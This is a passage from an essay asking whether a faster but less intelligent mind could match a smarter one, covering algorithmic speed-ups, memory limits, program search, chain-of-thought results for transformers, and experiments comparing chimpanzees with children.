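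This works only if the person has a verifier, such as a proof checker, that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise the right answer would be lost among the wrong ones, like the chimpanzee's typed formula. The search would also take impossibly long. A program of 1,000 bits, which is shorter than this paragraph, is one of about 10^301 programs of that length. Bostrom hoped that a program for general intelligence might be simple enough to memorise, but that would not make it quick to find. The program may also be simple only before it has learned anything. He had in mind a plain neural network with a simple learning rule, but a large network can contain hundreds of billions of numbers once it has finished learning.

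### Following steps without understanding them

Yudkowsky accepts that people are universal in Turing's sense but thinks little follows from this about what they can understand. He imagines people who cannot grasp linear algebra but who never die or get bored. With an endless paper tape, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the people moving the pencil wouldn't, because the necessary representations would be on the tape and not in their brains. Yudkowsky says that an immortal mouse and most complex systems would also count as universal by this standard.

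Work on language models suggests that he is right about how low the bar for universality is. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) notes that a deterministic model that reads only a limited amount of text can be in only finitely many states, so it cannot be universal alone. When Schuurmans gave such a model a simple external memory and a set of prompts, it could simulate Neary and Woods's machine exactly, without retraining. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) replaces the separate memory with the model's own growing text, which serves as a tape. With one fixed set of instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 of the necessary rules. In principle, that model can therefore compute anything that any later model can, though this did not make it any better at physics.

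Someone who only wants the answer can reply that none of this matters, because if the tape ends with a correct theory of gravity, the theory is just as useful whether or not the person with the pencil understands it. The simulated von Neumann could also teach his pupil linear algebra, and with unlimited time he could try a thousand different explanations. This would help anyone who had only lacked a good teacher, but not a mouse or a person who could not form the necessary representations.

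Another commenter on the Egan interview, Harald Striepe, suggests that understanding takes enough working memory to hold several parts of a problem in mind at once. A notebook doesn't fully replace this, since a person can look at only so much of it at a time. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* offers a good answer: people group the parts of a system together and reason about the group's overall behaviour. A chess player, for example, may see a castled king, its rook and the three pawns in front as a single pattern. By grouping repeatedly, people can reason about systems far too big to hold in mind. But this works only if the system has some simpler overall behaviour. If an idea's parts all affected one another and had no useful summary, we might never be able to hold it in mind, even though a larger mind could.

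### When there isn't enough time

Deutsch concedes in the interview that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe. His example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Comparing every route through 30 cities at a billion routes a second would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Better methods need far fewer steps, but simulating a greater mind by hand could be as impractical as checking every route.

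He replies that time limits the greater mind too, and that people can speed up their own thinking with the same technology that makes an AI fast, such as better hardware. Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain so easily. A computer on the desk speeds up only the work that its owner can hand over. If a tenth of the work has to happen in the owner's head, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast. Copying the brain into software would remove this limit, but then the reply depends on a technology that nobody has. Egan's exception for outside events also remains, because the Amiga may reach the correct answer long after the iMac has acted on it.

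### The threshold hypothesis

Leong suggests there might be a threshold of general intelligence. If so, some finite speed-up would always be enough for a mind above it, but no speed-up would be enough for a mind below it. The threshold would have to be something like the ability to find new methods and form new concepts without a trainer. It can't be universality alone, because trained poodles have that.

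The hypothesis requires that a chimpanzee's progress level off somewhere below relativity, even with paper and unlimited time. It also requires that human progress never level off, at least for people who can write things down and learn from what they wrote. There must be no second threshold above us, such as the ability Yudkowsky suggests some minds could have to rewrite their own code to suit each problem. And if matching a greater mind requires understanding, people must be able to form every concept that any such mind uses.

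A long record without discoveries doesn't prove that a species is below the threshold. On Deutsch's account, early humans had all the mental ability they needed, but their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years. Anyone who had watched them for the first hundred thousand years would have concluded that their progress had levelled off for good. A few centuries of rapid discovery also don't prove that our species has no ceiling.

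Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that the exchange rate between speed and intelligence is finite, which also holds for a chimpanzee typing Einstein's formula at random. It doesn't specify whether matching a somewhat cleverer mind takes a speed-up of ten or of 10^300, or how quickly the figure rises as the gap widens. If the figure is ten, a faster computer might close the gap, but if it is 10^300, people above the threshold would be no better off in practice than the chimpanzee below it.

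## How much speed a better method is worth

For exactly defined tasks, the theory of algorithms gives a rough estimate of how much speed a better method is worth. It classifies methods by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Adding the numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes n − 1 steps, so doubling n roughly doubles the work. Sorting n names by comparing each name with all the others takes about n² steps, so doubling n quadruples the work. Finding the right setting of n on-off switches by trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps, so each extra switch doubles the work.

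### What a faster machine can do in an hour

Suppose the largest problem a computer can solve in an hour has size N, and a new computer is k times faster. The new computer can take k times as many steps in an hour. If the number of steps is proportional to the problem's size n, it can solve a problem k times as large. If the number of steps grows as n², it can solve one only √k times as large. If the number grows as b^n, each extra unit of size multiplies the work by b, so the speed-up adds only log k / log b units, the power to which b must be raised to give k.

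*Understanding Time Complexity*, a UBC course page, reproduces the figures for a thousand-fold speed-up from Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook on hard problems. The table rounds these figures, and its last column applies the same formulas to a million-fold speed-up.

| Steps needed | Largest problem at 1,000 times the speed | Largest problem at 1,000,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times as large | 1,000,000 times as large |
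| n² | 32 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
| n³ | 10 times as large | 100 times as large |
| 2^n | 10 units larger | 20 units larger |
| 3^n | 6.3 units larger | 12.6 units larger |

OpenDSA's *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures*, an online textbook, gives the example of a machine that takes an hour to sort 10,000 records. A machine ten times faster can sort 100,000 in an hour if the work grows in proportion to the number of records. If the work grows with the square of that number, the faster machine can sort only about 31,600.

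The speed-up needed to make up for a worse method also depends on n. Good sorting methods take about n × log₂ n steps. The method that takes n² steps must run about 750 times faster to keep up with one of them on 10,000 names, and about 50,000 times faster on a million names. A million-fold speed-up would be enough for lists of up to about 25 million names.

An exponential method falls behind much sooner. To match a method that takes n³ steps, one that takes 2^n steps must run 131 times faster when n is 20, 17 million times faster when n is 40, and five trillion times faster when n is 60. At a millionth of a second per step, according to UBC, the n³ method takes about a fifth of a second at n = 60, while the 2^n method takes 366 centuries. A million-fold speed-up would cut the 366 centuries to 13 days, but increasing n to 80 would bring the time back to about 366 centuries.

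### Looking further ahead

Many problems that call for planning have this exponential form, because each step allows several next steps. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. Looking d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 35^d positions. With b = 35, a thousand-fold speed-up lets the player look log 1,000 / log 35, or about 1.9, moves further ahead, which is slightly less than one extra move by each side. In Go, where players have about 250 legal moves, the same speed-up adds only 1.25 moves.

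A better method can add much more. Suppose a chess program has found a safe move and is considering a second. If it finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies. This method, called alpha–beta pruning, chooses the same move as the full search. If the program also examines the best moves first, the number of positions falls to about 6^d, since 6 is roughly the square root of 35. The program can then look about twice as far ahead without any speed-up. With b = 6, a thousand-fold speed-up adds about 3.9 more moves.

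To keep up with the program that prunes, the program without pruning would have to run (35/6)^d times faster, where d is the depth of the search in moves. For a search eight moves deep, that is about 1.3 million times faster, so a millionfold speedup would almost be enough. For a search twelve moves deep, it is about 1.6 billion times faster.

Pruning saves this much only if the program is good at guessing which moves are best. A program that always examined the worst moves first would save nothing. Good judgement therefore reduces b, while speed only increases k, and the advantage of a smaller b grows with every further move the program looks ahead.

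Strong chess programs have greatly reduced b. The Chessprogramming wiki puts it near or below two, measured as how many times more positions a program examines when it looks one move further ahead. In *Branching Factor of top engines*, a 2013 forum post, Kai Laskos tested leading programs on 30 positions and found an average of 1.86 for Houdini 3. At that rate, a thousand-fold speed-up lets a program look about 11 moves further ahead. However, these programs also skip or cut short the analysis of moves that merely look bad, so they can miss something that a full search to the same depth would find. The formula also doesn't predict how many more games a player wins by looking further ahead.

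### What a small memory rules out

The formulas so far apply only if the weaker reasoner has room to store its work. A machine with s bits of memory and no external store has at most 2^s states, so it must start repeating itself within 2^s steps however fast it runs, like the earlier mind with 20 bits.

Each extra bit of memory doubles the longest time a machine can run before repeating itself, so this limit soon stops mattering in practice. At one step per second, a machine with 60 bits could run for about 36 billion years. A more serious consequence of a small memory is that the machine cannot tell certain situations apart.

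Suppose someone reads out a string of 100 binary digits, then another, and asks whether the two were the same. There are 2^100 possible first strings. A listener with 99 bits of memory has only 2^99 states, so at least two different first strings must leave it in the same state. Call them A and B. If the second string is A, the listener will give the same answer whether the first was A or B, and that answer will be wrong in one of the two cases. Thinking faster doesn't change this, so no speedup would let the listener match one with a few more bits of memory on this task.

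A pencil and paper remove the problem, because the listener can write down the first string and compare it with the second one digit at a time, keeping only the current digit and its place in mind. Paper that holds e bits multiplies the number of possible states by 2^e, and the listener can always fetch more paper. Speed also becomes useful again, because finding and copying things takes many steps, which a faster listener finishes sooner.

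A reasoner can also save memory by recomputing results when it needs them instead of storing them. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any calculation of t steps can run in this way using memory proportional to √(t log t), far less than most researchers had thought possible. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this is about six million units of memory, compared with about 25 billion under the best previous result, from the 1970s.

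The method divides the calculation into blocks of steps, each of which depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks. The machine recomputes those results instead of storing them all, using a technique by James Cook and Ian Mertz that takes surprisingly little memory. It may recompute the same block many times, and the theorem guarantees a saving only in memory, not in time. A fast reasoner could therefore make up for some missing memory by redoing its work, but it might need an enormous speed-up. The proof applies to Turing machines with several tapes, and Williams doesn't know how to extend it to every kind of computer.

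### Searching for a missing method

So far, each reasoner has had a method that eventually works. If the weaker one has no method but does have a verifier, it can still search through every possible program. In 1973 Leonid Levin worked out an efficient way to divide the time among the programs.

Hutter (2002) explains the procedure in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. A program of L bits gets 1/2^L of the running time, so a three-bit program gets an eighth, and each extra bit halves the share. The programs must use a code in which these shares add up to no more than one. Whenever a program produces an answer, the verifier checks it. If an L-bit program would take T steps to solve the problem by itself, including the time to check the answer, the whole search takes at most about 2^L × T steps.

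Suppose a stronger reasoner knows a 20-bit program that solves a problem in 1,000 steps. Levin's search would take up to about a billion steps to solve it, because 2^20 is about a million, so it might have to run up to about a million times faster to finish in the same time. A speed-up of k makes up for log₂ k missing bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand-fold speed-up, 20 for a million-fold and 30 for a billion-fold. Ordinary computer text uses 8 bits per letter, so 20 bits is two and a half letters. If the missing program is 1,000 bits long, a million-fold speed-up still leaves the equivalent of about 980 bits to find.

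People rarely start from nothing. A programmer who already knows useful routines can describe a new program as a short combination of them, and a search that tries short combinations first finds it much sooner. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff made this point in the 1980s. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) turns it into a theorem, "Information is Speed", which states that the logarithm of the greatest speed-up past data can give a universal solver equals the amount of information the data share with the solution. If one mind's experience contains 20 bits of information about the solution that another mind lacks, that experience is worth as much as running about a million times faster.

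The same theory limits how much experience can help. Achille and Soatto show that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that generates the data. If the world's regularities fitted into 20 bits, even a perfect education could make a mind only about a million times faster at finding solutions. The real world presumably has far more structure than that, so an educated mind could have a much larger advantage over an ignorant one.

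This is one reason why teaching can accomplish much more than speed. A person can read a 1,000-bit program in about a minute, but finding it by blind search could take 2^1,000 times as long as running it. If Hanson is right about the importance of knowledge, people would gain far more from reading what a future AI had written than from trying to rediscover it.

Checking partial results helps nearly as much. Suppose a solution needs an idea of 100 bits. If the verifier can check only the whole idea, the search may have to try 2^100 possibilities, or about 10^30. If the idea instead consists of five 20-bit parts, and the verifier can confirm each one before the search moves on, the search needs at most about five million attempts. A speed-up of five million would then achieve what would take a speed-up of 10^30 without partial checks. The speed-up needed for a discovery like relativity therefore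 depends heavily on whether it comes in small steps that a thinker can check along the way.

The speed of the verifier matters too. A proof checker can run faster along with everything else, but testing theories of gravity requires experiments. If each of a million candidate theories needed a separate month-long experiment, run one after another, the experiments alone would take about 83,000 years.

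Achille and Soatto also argue that a solver with a verifier and unlimited time doesn't need to learn anything. It could prove a theorem by going through every possible proof, without studying mathematics. They call systems that work this way "savants" and propose judging intelligence by success per unit of time. This measure seems sensible for comparing problem-solvers. It also means that a fast, ignorant mind could match an expert on a list of solved problems while having very little to teach anyone.

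### Hutter's algorithm and its hidden cost

Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2^L. The algorithm starts from an exact definition of the problem, such as a slow program known to be correct. It uses 10% of its time to search through all possible proofs for any that show another program always gives the same answers within a certain time limit. It uses another 10% to calculate those limits for the case at hand, and the remaining 80% to run whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

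The total time is at most 5t + du + c. Here t is the proven time limit of whichever program one compares the algorithm with, and u is the time it takes to calculate that limit, which is usually tiny compared with t. Both d and c depend on the program but not on the particular case. For large enough problems, one fixed algorithm is therefore only about five times slower than any method whose correctness and speed can be proved, including methods that nobody has found yet. For example, nobody knew in 2002 whether one could multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n² log n steps. If a provable method existed, Hutter's algorithm would already match its growth rate.

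The apparent exchange rate of five leaves out the time the algorithm needs to find the proof, which it must do before it can use the better program. That time is included in c. For a proof of l bits, c is roughly 40 × 2^(l+1) × l², or about 10^309 steps for a proof of only 1,000 bits. Running a million times faster would cut this to the time that 10^303 steps take at the old speed. Hutter admits that the bounds on d and c are "tremendous" and warns that formulas that leave out constants can be badly misleading.

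The stronger reasoner's advantage may have no upper limit either. Hutter mentions a theorem by Manuel Blum that for some problems, every algorithm has a faster one, so there is no best method to catch up with. Hutter's algorithm gets around the theorem by considering only programs that come with proofs.

### Language models that write out their steps

These questions about memory and serial depth have practical importance for modern AI. Language models are built on transformers, neural networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, but it needs the previous layer's results before it can start. One pass through the network therefore has the same serial depth however long the text is.

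A faster chip lets the network finish the same pass sooner, with the same answer. The model can increase its serial depth, the number of steps it takes in sequence, by writing a token, adding it to the text and processing the longer text again. Researchers call this series of written steps a chain of thought, and the text also serves as a kind of external memory.

Someone given five cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them can easily work out the final order by writing down the new order after each instruction. A transformer that has to answer in one pass cannot work out the final order for lists of every length, unless a widely held conjecture about parallel computation is wrong. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task and two others that seem to require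 many steps in sequence. The networks succeeded with only a few layers when they used written steps, but needed a great many layers or failed when they didn't.

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use T written steps to compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. Roughly, it writes down the output of one gate at a time and looks up earlier outputs when it needs them. If the conjecture holds, the exchange rate for a network that answers in one pass is therefore infinite for long enough lists of cup instructions. The rate becomes finite when the same kind of network can write out its steps.

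The number of written steps makes a large difference to what a transformer can do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how large for an input of n tokens. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of n, about 20 steps for a million tokens, transformers gain little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no particular problem where these steps help. With about n steps, transformers can follow any fixed set of rules like the cup instructions. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows this way.

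Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a suitable transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t steps. A transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct one from what it has written. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain how in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of such results. The written tokens record what the machine did at each step. The transformer adds up all the past movements to work out where on the tape the machine is, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote then.

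Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, studied a network of fixed size whose window holds only the last s tokens. However long it writes, it can solve exactly the problems that a machine with about s units of memory can. The limit on memory therefore applies to language models too, unless they have a longer window or an external store. With a long enough window, such a network could carry out Levin's search, but this would take as long as it does on any other machine.

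Imitating a machine in a short window can also be slow. According to *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang's network has to write at least on the order of s tokens for each step of a machine with s units of memory. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) reduces this number and considers networks that run through their layers several times before writing each token. For a machine with a million units of memory, one version of the method would write 1,000 tokens per step instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. If the network ran through its layers ten times per token, it would write only 100 tokens per step but still make 1,000 passes through the layers, so most of the computation would happen inside the network without being written out.

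*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives another construction, which works even if each of the network's internal weights can take only three values. The network writes about one token for each step of the machine, but it needs more layers for longer calculations, though their number grows slowly.

Other researchers have proved that long chains of thought are sometimes unavoidable. For a simplified kind of transformer, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that many problems need a number of written steps at least proportional to n, the length of the input. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that some problems need at least n² steps, others n³, and so on for every higher power. It adds that for a large family of difficult problems, including the travelling salesman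 problem, no chain of thought can stay within a fixed power of n unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that whenever a computer can check an answer quickly, it can also find one quickly.

These results concern the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem may require a long series of steps in general even though a shortcut works for most cases people meet in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough and much quicker to find.

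### What a network could do and what it learns to do

The positive results about transformers show that some setting of the weights would work. They don't show that training would find that setting, or that any existing language model has it. An untrained network is much like the chimpanzee with plenty of paper but no program to follow.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained networks that answer in one pass. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that a task would be easy. This makes sense because researchers usually show that a task is easy by designing the weights by hand, and training may never produce those weights.

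For example, according to several of the theories, it is easy to determine whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Yet the networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained could not learn the right answers even for their training examples. Li and colleagues report that a single layer was enough in their experiments, so the result probably depends on the training method. Predictions that a task is hard can be wrong too. Some of the theories assume that each part of a network can attend to only one token at a time, which implies that networks will struggle to determine whether most of the digits are ones. Real networks can average over many tokens, and they learned this task well.

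If a theorem shows that no setting of a realistic transformer's weights can solve a problem, no amount of training will help. The positive theorems show that some setting can solve a problem, but not that training will find it. A trained model with unlimited time and paper might still write the wrong steps, repeat itself or stop too early, so experiments are needed to measure how much a real model gains from writing more.

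### Cheap, expensive and impossible gaps

A small speedup is enough to close the gap when the weaker reasoner has a sound method that takes more steps than the stronger one's, and the difference in steps grows only as a modest power of the problem's size. Examples include sorting names by a slow method and working through a long calculation on paper, even if a cleverer person could do parts of it in their head.

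When a weaker reasoner has to make up for poor judgement or missing ideas by trying more possibilities, the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the gap. A million-fold speed-up then lets it search only about four moves deeper in unpruned chess, or search for programs about 20 bits longer. That can still be enough to close a small gap, such as when a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a result and can check each guess quickly, but it makes almost no difference to a gap of 100 bits.

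No speed-up helps a reasoner that has too little memory for the task and nowhere to write intermediate results, or one that cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Nor does it help a network that must answer in a single pass when the problem needs more sequential steps than the network has layers.

Changes other than speed can make an impossible gap possible to close with a lot of computation, or greatly reduce the computation needed to close a gap that was already closable. A notebook, a good hint or a way to check partial results may help more than any speed-up engineers could build. The chimpanzee's prospects therefore depend on whether it could use such help and on how many bits it is missing. The theory of algorithms doesn't give that number for relativity, and nobody has measured it.

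## What separates chimpanzees from humans

Nobody knows how far a chimpanzee is from discovering relativity, but psychologists have tested chimpanzees on much simpler problems, often alongside young children. Some experiments lasted months, so they also give some idea of whether more time can supply what a chimpanzee lacks.

### Chimpanzees and two-year-olds

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half to compare two explanations of human abilities. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a bigger brain makes people better at everything, including remembering, learning and planning. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, young children have special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, which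 they use to acquire most of what makes adults so capable. The researchers chose children who could already talk but were years away from reading or school.

The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on some of the individual tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
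| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results support the cultural hypothesis rather than the general one. However, much of the social gap comes from the learning-by-demonstration task, which makes up a third of the social score even though each participant had only three trials. Without that task, the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20. Guessing also raised scores on most of the physical tasks, which could hide real differences between the children and chimpanzees.

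The children also did better than the chimpanzees on most of the tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be a difference in individual thinking, and it would matter a great deal for physics.

The age difference makes the results harder to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. A child who at two and a half matches these chimpanzees will be far ahead of them by twenty, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that later lead comes from teaching and how much from the brain maturing.

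### Ayumu's memory

The popular claim that chimpanzees have better working memories than people goes back to a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa with a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. He succeeded about 79% of the time, and none of the nine people who tried the task did nearly as well.

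But unlike the people, Ayumu had practised extensively. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) found that two people matched him once they had practised. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) reports that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students to do better than Ayumu. In *The Chimp Challenge* (Roberts and Quillinan), about 170 people played an online version of the game, and 66 came within five percentage points of his score on five numerals. This version was somewhat easier because the numerals always ran in sequence from 1.

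Ayumu may still be better with more numerals. Roberts and Quillinan cite a report of chimpanzees remembering eight numerals about 80% of the time after seeing them for 210 milliseconds, while their own players got nine right in only 75 of 2,347 attempts. Matsuzawa, in *Primate Memory*, says that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals, even when the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one. People can usually do that version if they study the screen for ten to twenty seconds, roughly 50 to 100 times as long as 210 milliseconds, so humans may need the speed-up on this narrow task. The comparison is very rough because it compares trained chimpanzees with ordinary people and eight numerals with nine.

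Remembering a pattern after a glance is also different from keeping several ideas in mind and reasoning about them. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) review experiments and conclude that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, compared with the traditional figure of seven for adult humans. They put chimpanzees level with children of four or five. The exact ratio is doubtful, because some psychologists put the human figure nearer four, and Read first inferred the chimpanzee figure from how well different animals crack nuts.

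If Read and colleagues are right, a faster chimpanzee would still struggle with any idea that requires considering three or four parts together. People get around their own limits by writing things down and treating several parts as one. A chimpanzee would need to learn these methods before extra time could help it much.

Chimpanzees can learn some symbols. Matsuzawa's colleagues began training a chimpanzee called Ai in the late 1970s. She needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for eight objects, while two other chimpanzees needed 83 and 104. By five, Ai could label a display as "red", "pencil" and "5", and she later learned to tell all 26 capital letters apart. A speed-up would help with learning that is merely slow. But after more than four decades of such research, Matsuzawa still describes chimpanzees' capacity for language as limited, which suggests their progress levels off, at least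 with this kind of training.

### What months of trying could not teach

A more direct way to test the effect of time is to leave chimpanzees with a problem and see whether they ever solve it. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, did this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave each group a peanut dispenser. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole in the drawer, and let the drawer slide back.

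About 75 balls lay around each box. The chimpanzees clearly wanted the peanuts, and those in each group once broke off the lid to get them. But in three months, none worked the drawer properly. The boxes stayed for another eight months, and although the researchers weren't watching closely, the keepers never found a ball inside.

The researchers then took one female from each group aside for eight training sessions of about 20 minutes, with hints from a human. Over the next two months, the trained females used the box in front of the others, and 14 more chimpanzees learned how to do it. Each had watched at least nine successes. Rachel solved it after seeing nine and went on to do it 926 times. Many others watched and never learned, including Renate, who saw 406 successes.

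This comparison between time and teaching is imperfect because the researchers moved the box to the fence of the indoor building for the demonstrations and handed out the food themselves, and because a thief stole most of the video from the earlier months. But chimpanzees who had seen more successes tended to learn sooner, which supports the idea that they learned by watching.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues estimate that a chimpanzee that had watched ten successes would solve the box at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had watched none. By this rough estimate, a chimpanzee that had seen no demonstrations would have to be sped up at least 5.6 times to do as well. The estimate has no upper limit, because the data are also consistent with chimpanzees never solving the box without a demonstration, in which case no speed-up would be enough.

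Eleven months with 66 chimpanzees is about 60 chimpanzee-years. If each chimpanzee had a constant chance of discovering the trick, averaging once every 20 years, the chance of no discoveries in that time would be e^−3, or about 5%. The experiment therefore makes a much higher rate unlikely, but it doesn't rule out this rate or a lower one, such as once every thousand years. At one every 20 years, a chimpanzee with a million years would make 50,000 discoveries of this difficulty.

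Chimpanzees sometimes invent tool-using techniques on their own. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, a review of such cases, describes captive chimpanzees who reinvented part or all of a technique without anyone showing them.

Chimpanzees can sometimes learn a skill given enough time, but *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four captive chimpanzees didn't learn a harder skill, making and using sharp stone tools, under any of six teaching conditions.

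Faster thinking also wouldn't make the demonstrations come faster. To a chimpanzee sped up a thousandfold, a ten-second demonstration would seem to last nearly three hours. It could study each movement closely, but it would wait a very long time for the next demonstration.

### Building on earlier discoveries

A chimpanzee that invented fifty thousand separate tricks wouldn't arrive at physics unless it used some of them to make others. Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no one could have invented it alone. *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested for the processes behind it by giving a puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four. The box had three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward.

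Science News' *Kids flex cultural muscles* reports that the children worked in groups of four or five, and that at least two children in each successful group solved all three stages. The chimpanzees and monkeys, in groups of eight to 32, rarely got past the first stage. One female chimpanzee reached the last stage, but the researcher Kevin Laland says in Live Science's *Why Chimps Didn't Invent Computers* that her solution didn't seem to spread. The children taught and copied one another and shared rewards, and those who did so more tended to get further.

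The experiment supports the cultural explanation less strongly than it appears to, because it had no children working alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* supplies that comparison and finds that children can reach the final stage without help. Some of their advantage may therefore come from individual problem-solving. Victoria Horner, who studies chimpanzees, says in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* that chimpanzees take longer to invent something and need more demonstrations to pick it up, so their failure doesn't prove that they have no cumulative culture. If she is right, more time could close part of the gap.

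Chimpanzees also tend to stick with a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a reward from a box and then saw another chimpanzee use a better one. Only a small minority switched until the researchers made the old method much less efficient. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with 167 children aged three to five, most of whom switched. A sped-up chimpanzee that is satisfied with its method might therefore spend a thousand extra years repeating it.

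### A spider that plans slowly

In at least one animal, patience may partly make up for a small brain. Portia, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, has a brain that would fit on the head of a pin. Its main eyes see sharply but only across a narrow angle, so it has to scan its surroundings bit by bit. In laboratory tests, a spider on a perch sees prey and two routes, only one of which leads to the prey. To take either route, it has to climb down and lose sight of the prey. After a long look, the spiders choose the correct route more often than chance.

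These tests are good evidence that a tiny brain can plan a detour, but only weak evidence that time can make up for a small brain. The slow scanning makes up for the spider's narrow vision, which is a separate limitation from brain size. The spider might also follow a simple rule, such as tracing a route back from the prey with its eyes and starting again when it reaches a gap. It also has less to remember, because it can look at the scene again if it forgets something. A stronger test would vary how long the spiders could look and compare them with larger-brained animals on the same routes.

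### A lone human with a million years

If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is right, the lone chimpanzee should be compared with a human who also starts without language or teachers and has a million years to think, rather than with Einstein. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

A commenter on the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* claims that a chimpanzee and a human have virtually the same individual intelligence, citing children who grew up without human company. But such children have usually suffered severe neglect, so their difficulties are weak evidence of what a healthy human mind could do alone. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* makes the more moderate claim that chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones, such as language, imitation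 and teaching.

History gives some reason to doubt that the lone human would succeed. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. Even if only 10,000 people had been alive at any time before writing, they would have lived about two billion years in total, 2,000 times as long as the lone human. They also had language and company. But they spent much of their time finding food, and each had to learn everything from the beginning, so a single mind that remembered all its work might do better in far fewer years.

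Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, emphasises that when a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned during their lives disappears. A simple model shows how much this loss can limit a species' knowledge. Suppose each generation adds an amount of knowledge a and passes on a fraction r of what it has. If r is less than 1, knowledge levels off at a/(1 − r). That limit is 2a if each generation passes on half of its knowledge, and 100a if it passes on 99%. If each generation passes on everything, knowledge grows without limit. Two equally inventive species could therefore end up with very different amounts of knowledge.

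A chimpanzee that lives for a million years doesn't lose its knowledge by dying. If passing on knowledge were chimpanzees' only weakness, the thought experiment would remove much of their handicap, and a long-lived chimpanzee should do about as well as an equally long-lived human working alone. Anyone who expects the human to do much better must think the two also differ as individuals.

Many people who study physics learn it, while chimpanzees have learned only a modest set of symbols from decades of patient training. The ability to absorb a culture is an ability of individual brains. Explaining the human lead by culture therefore gives raw problem-solving a smaller role, but it still leaves a difference between human and chimpanzee brains.

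### Is culture a gain that happens only once?

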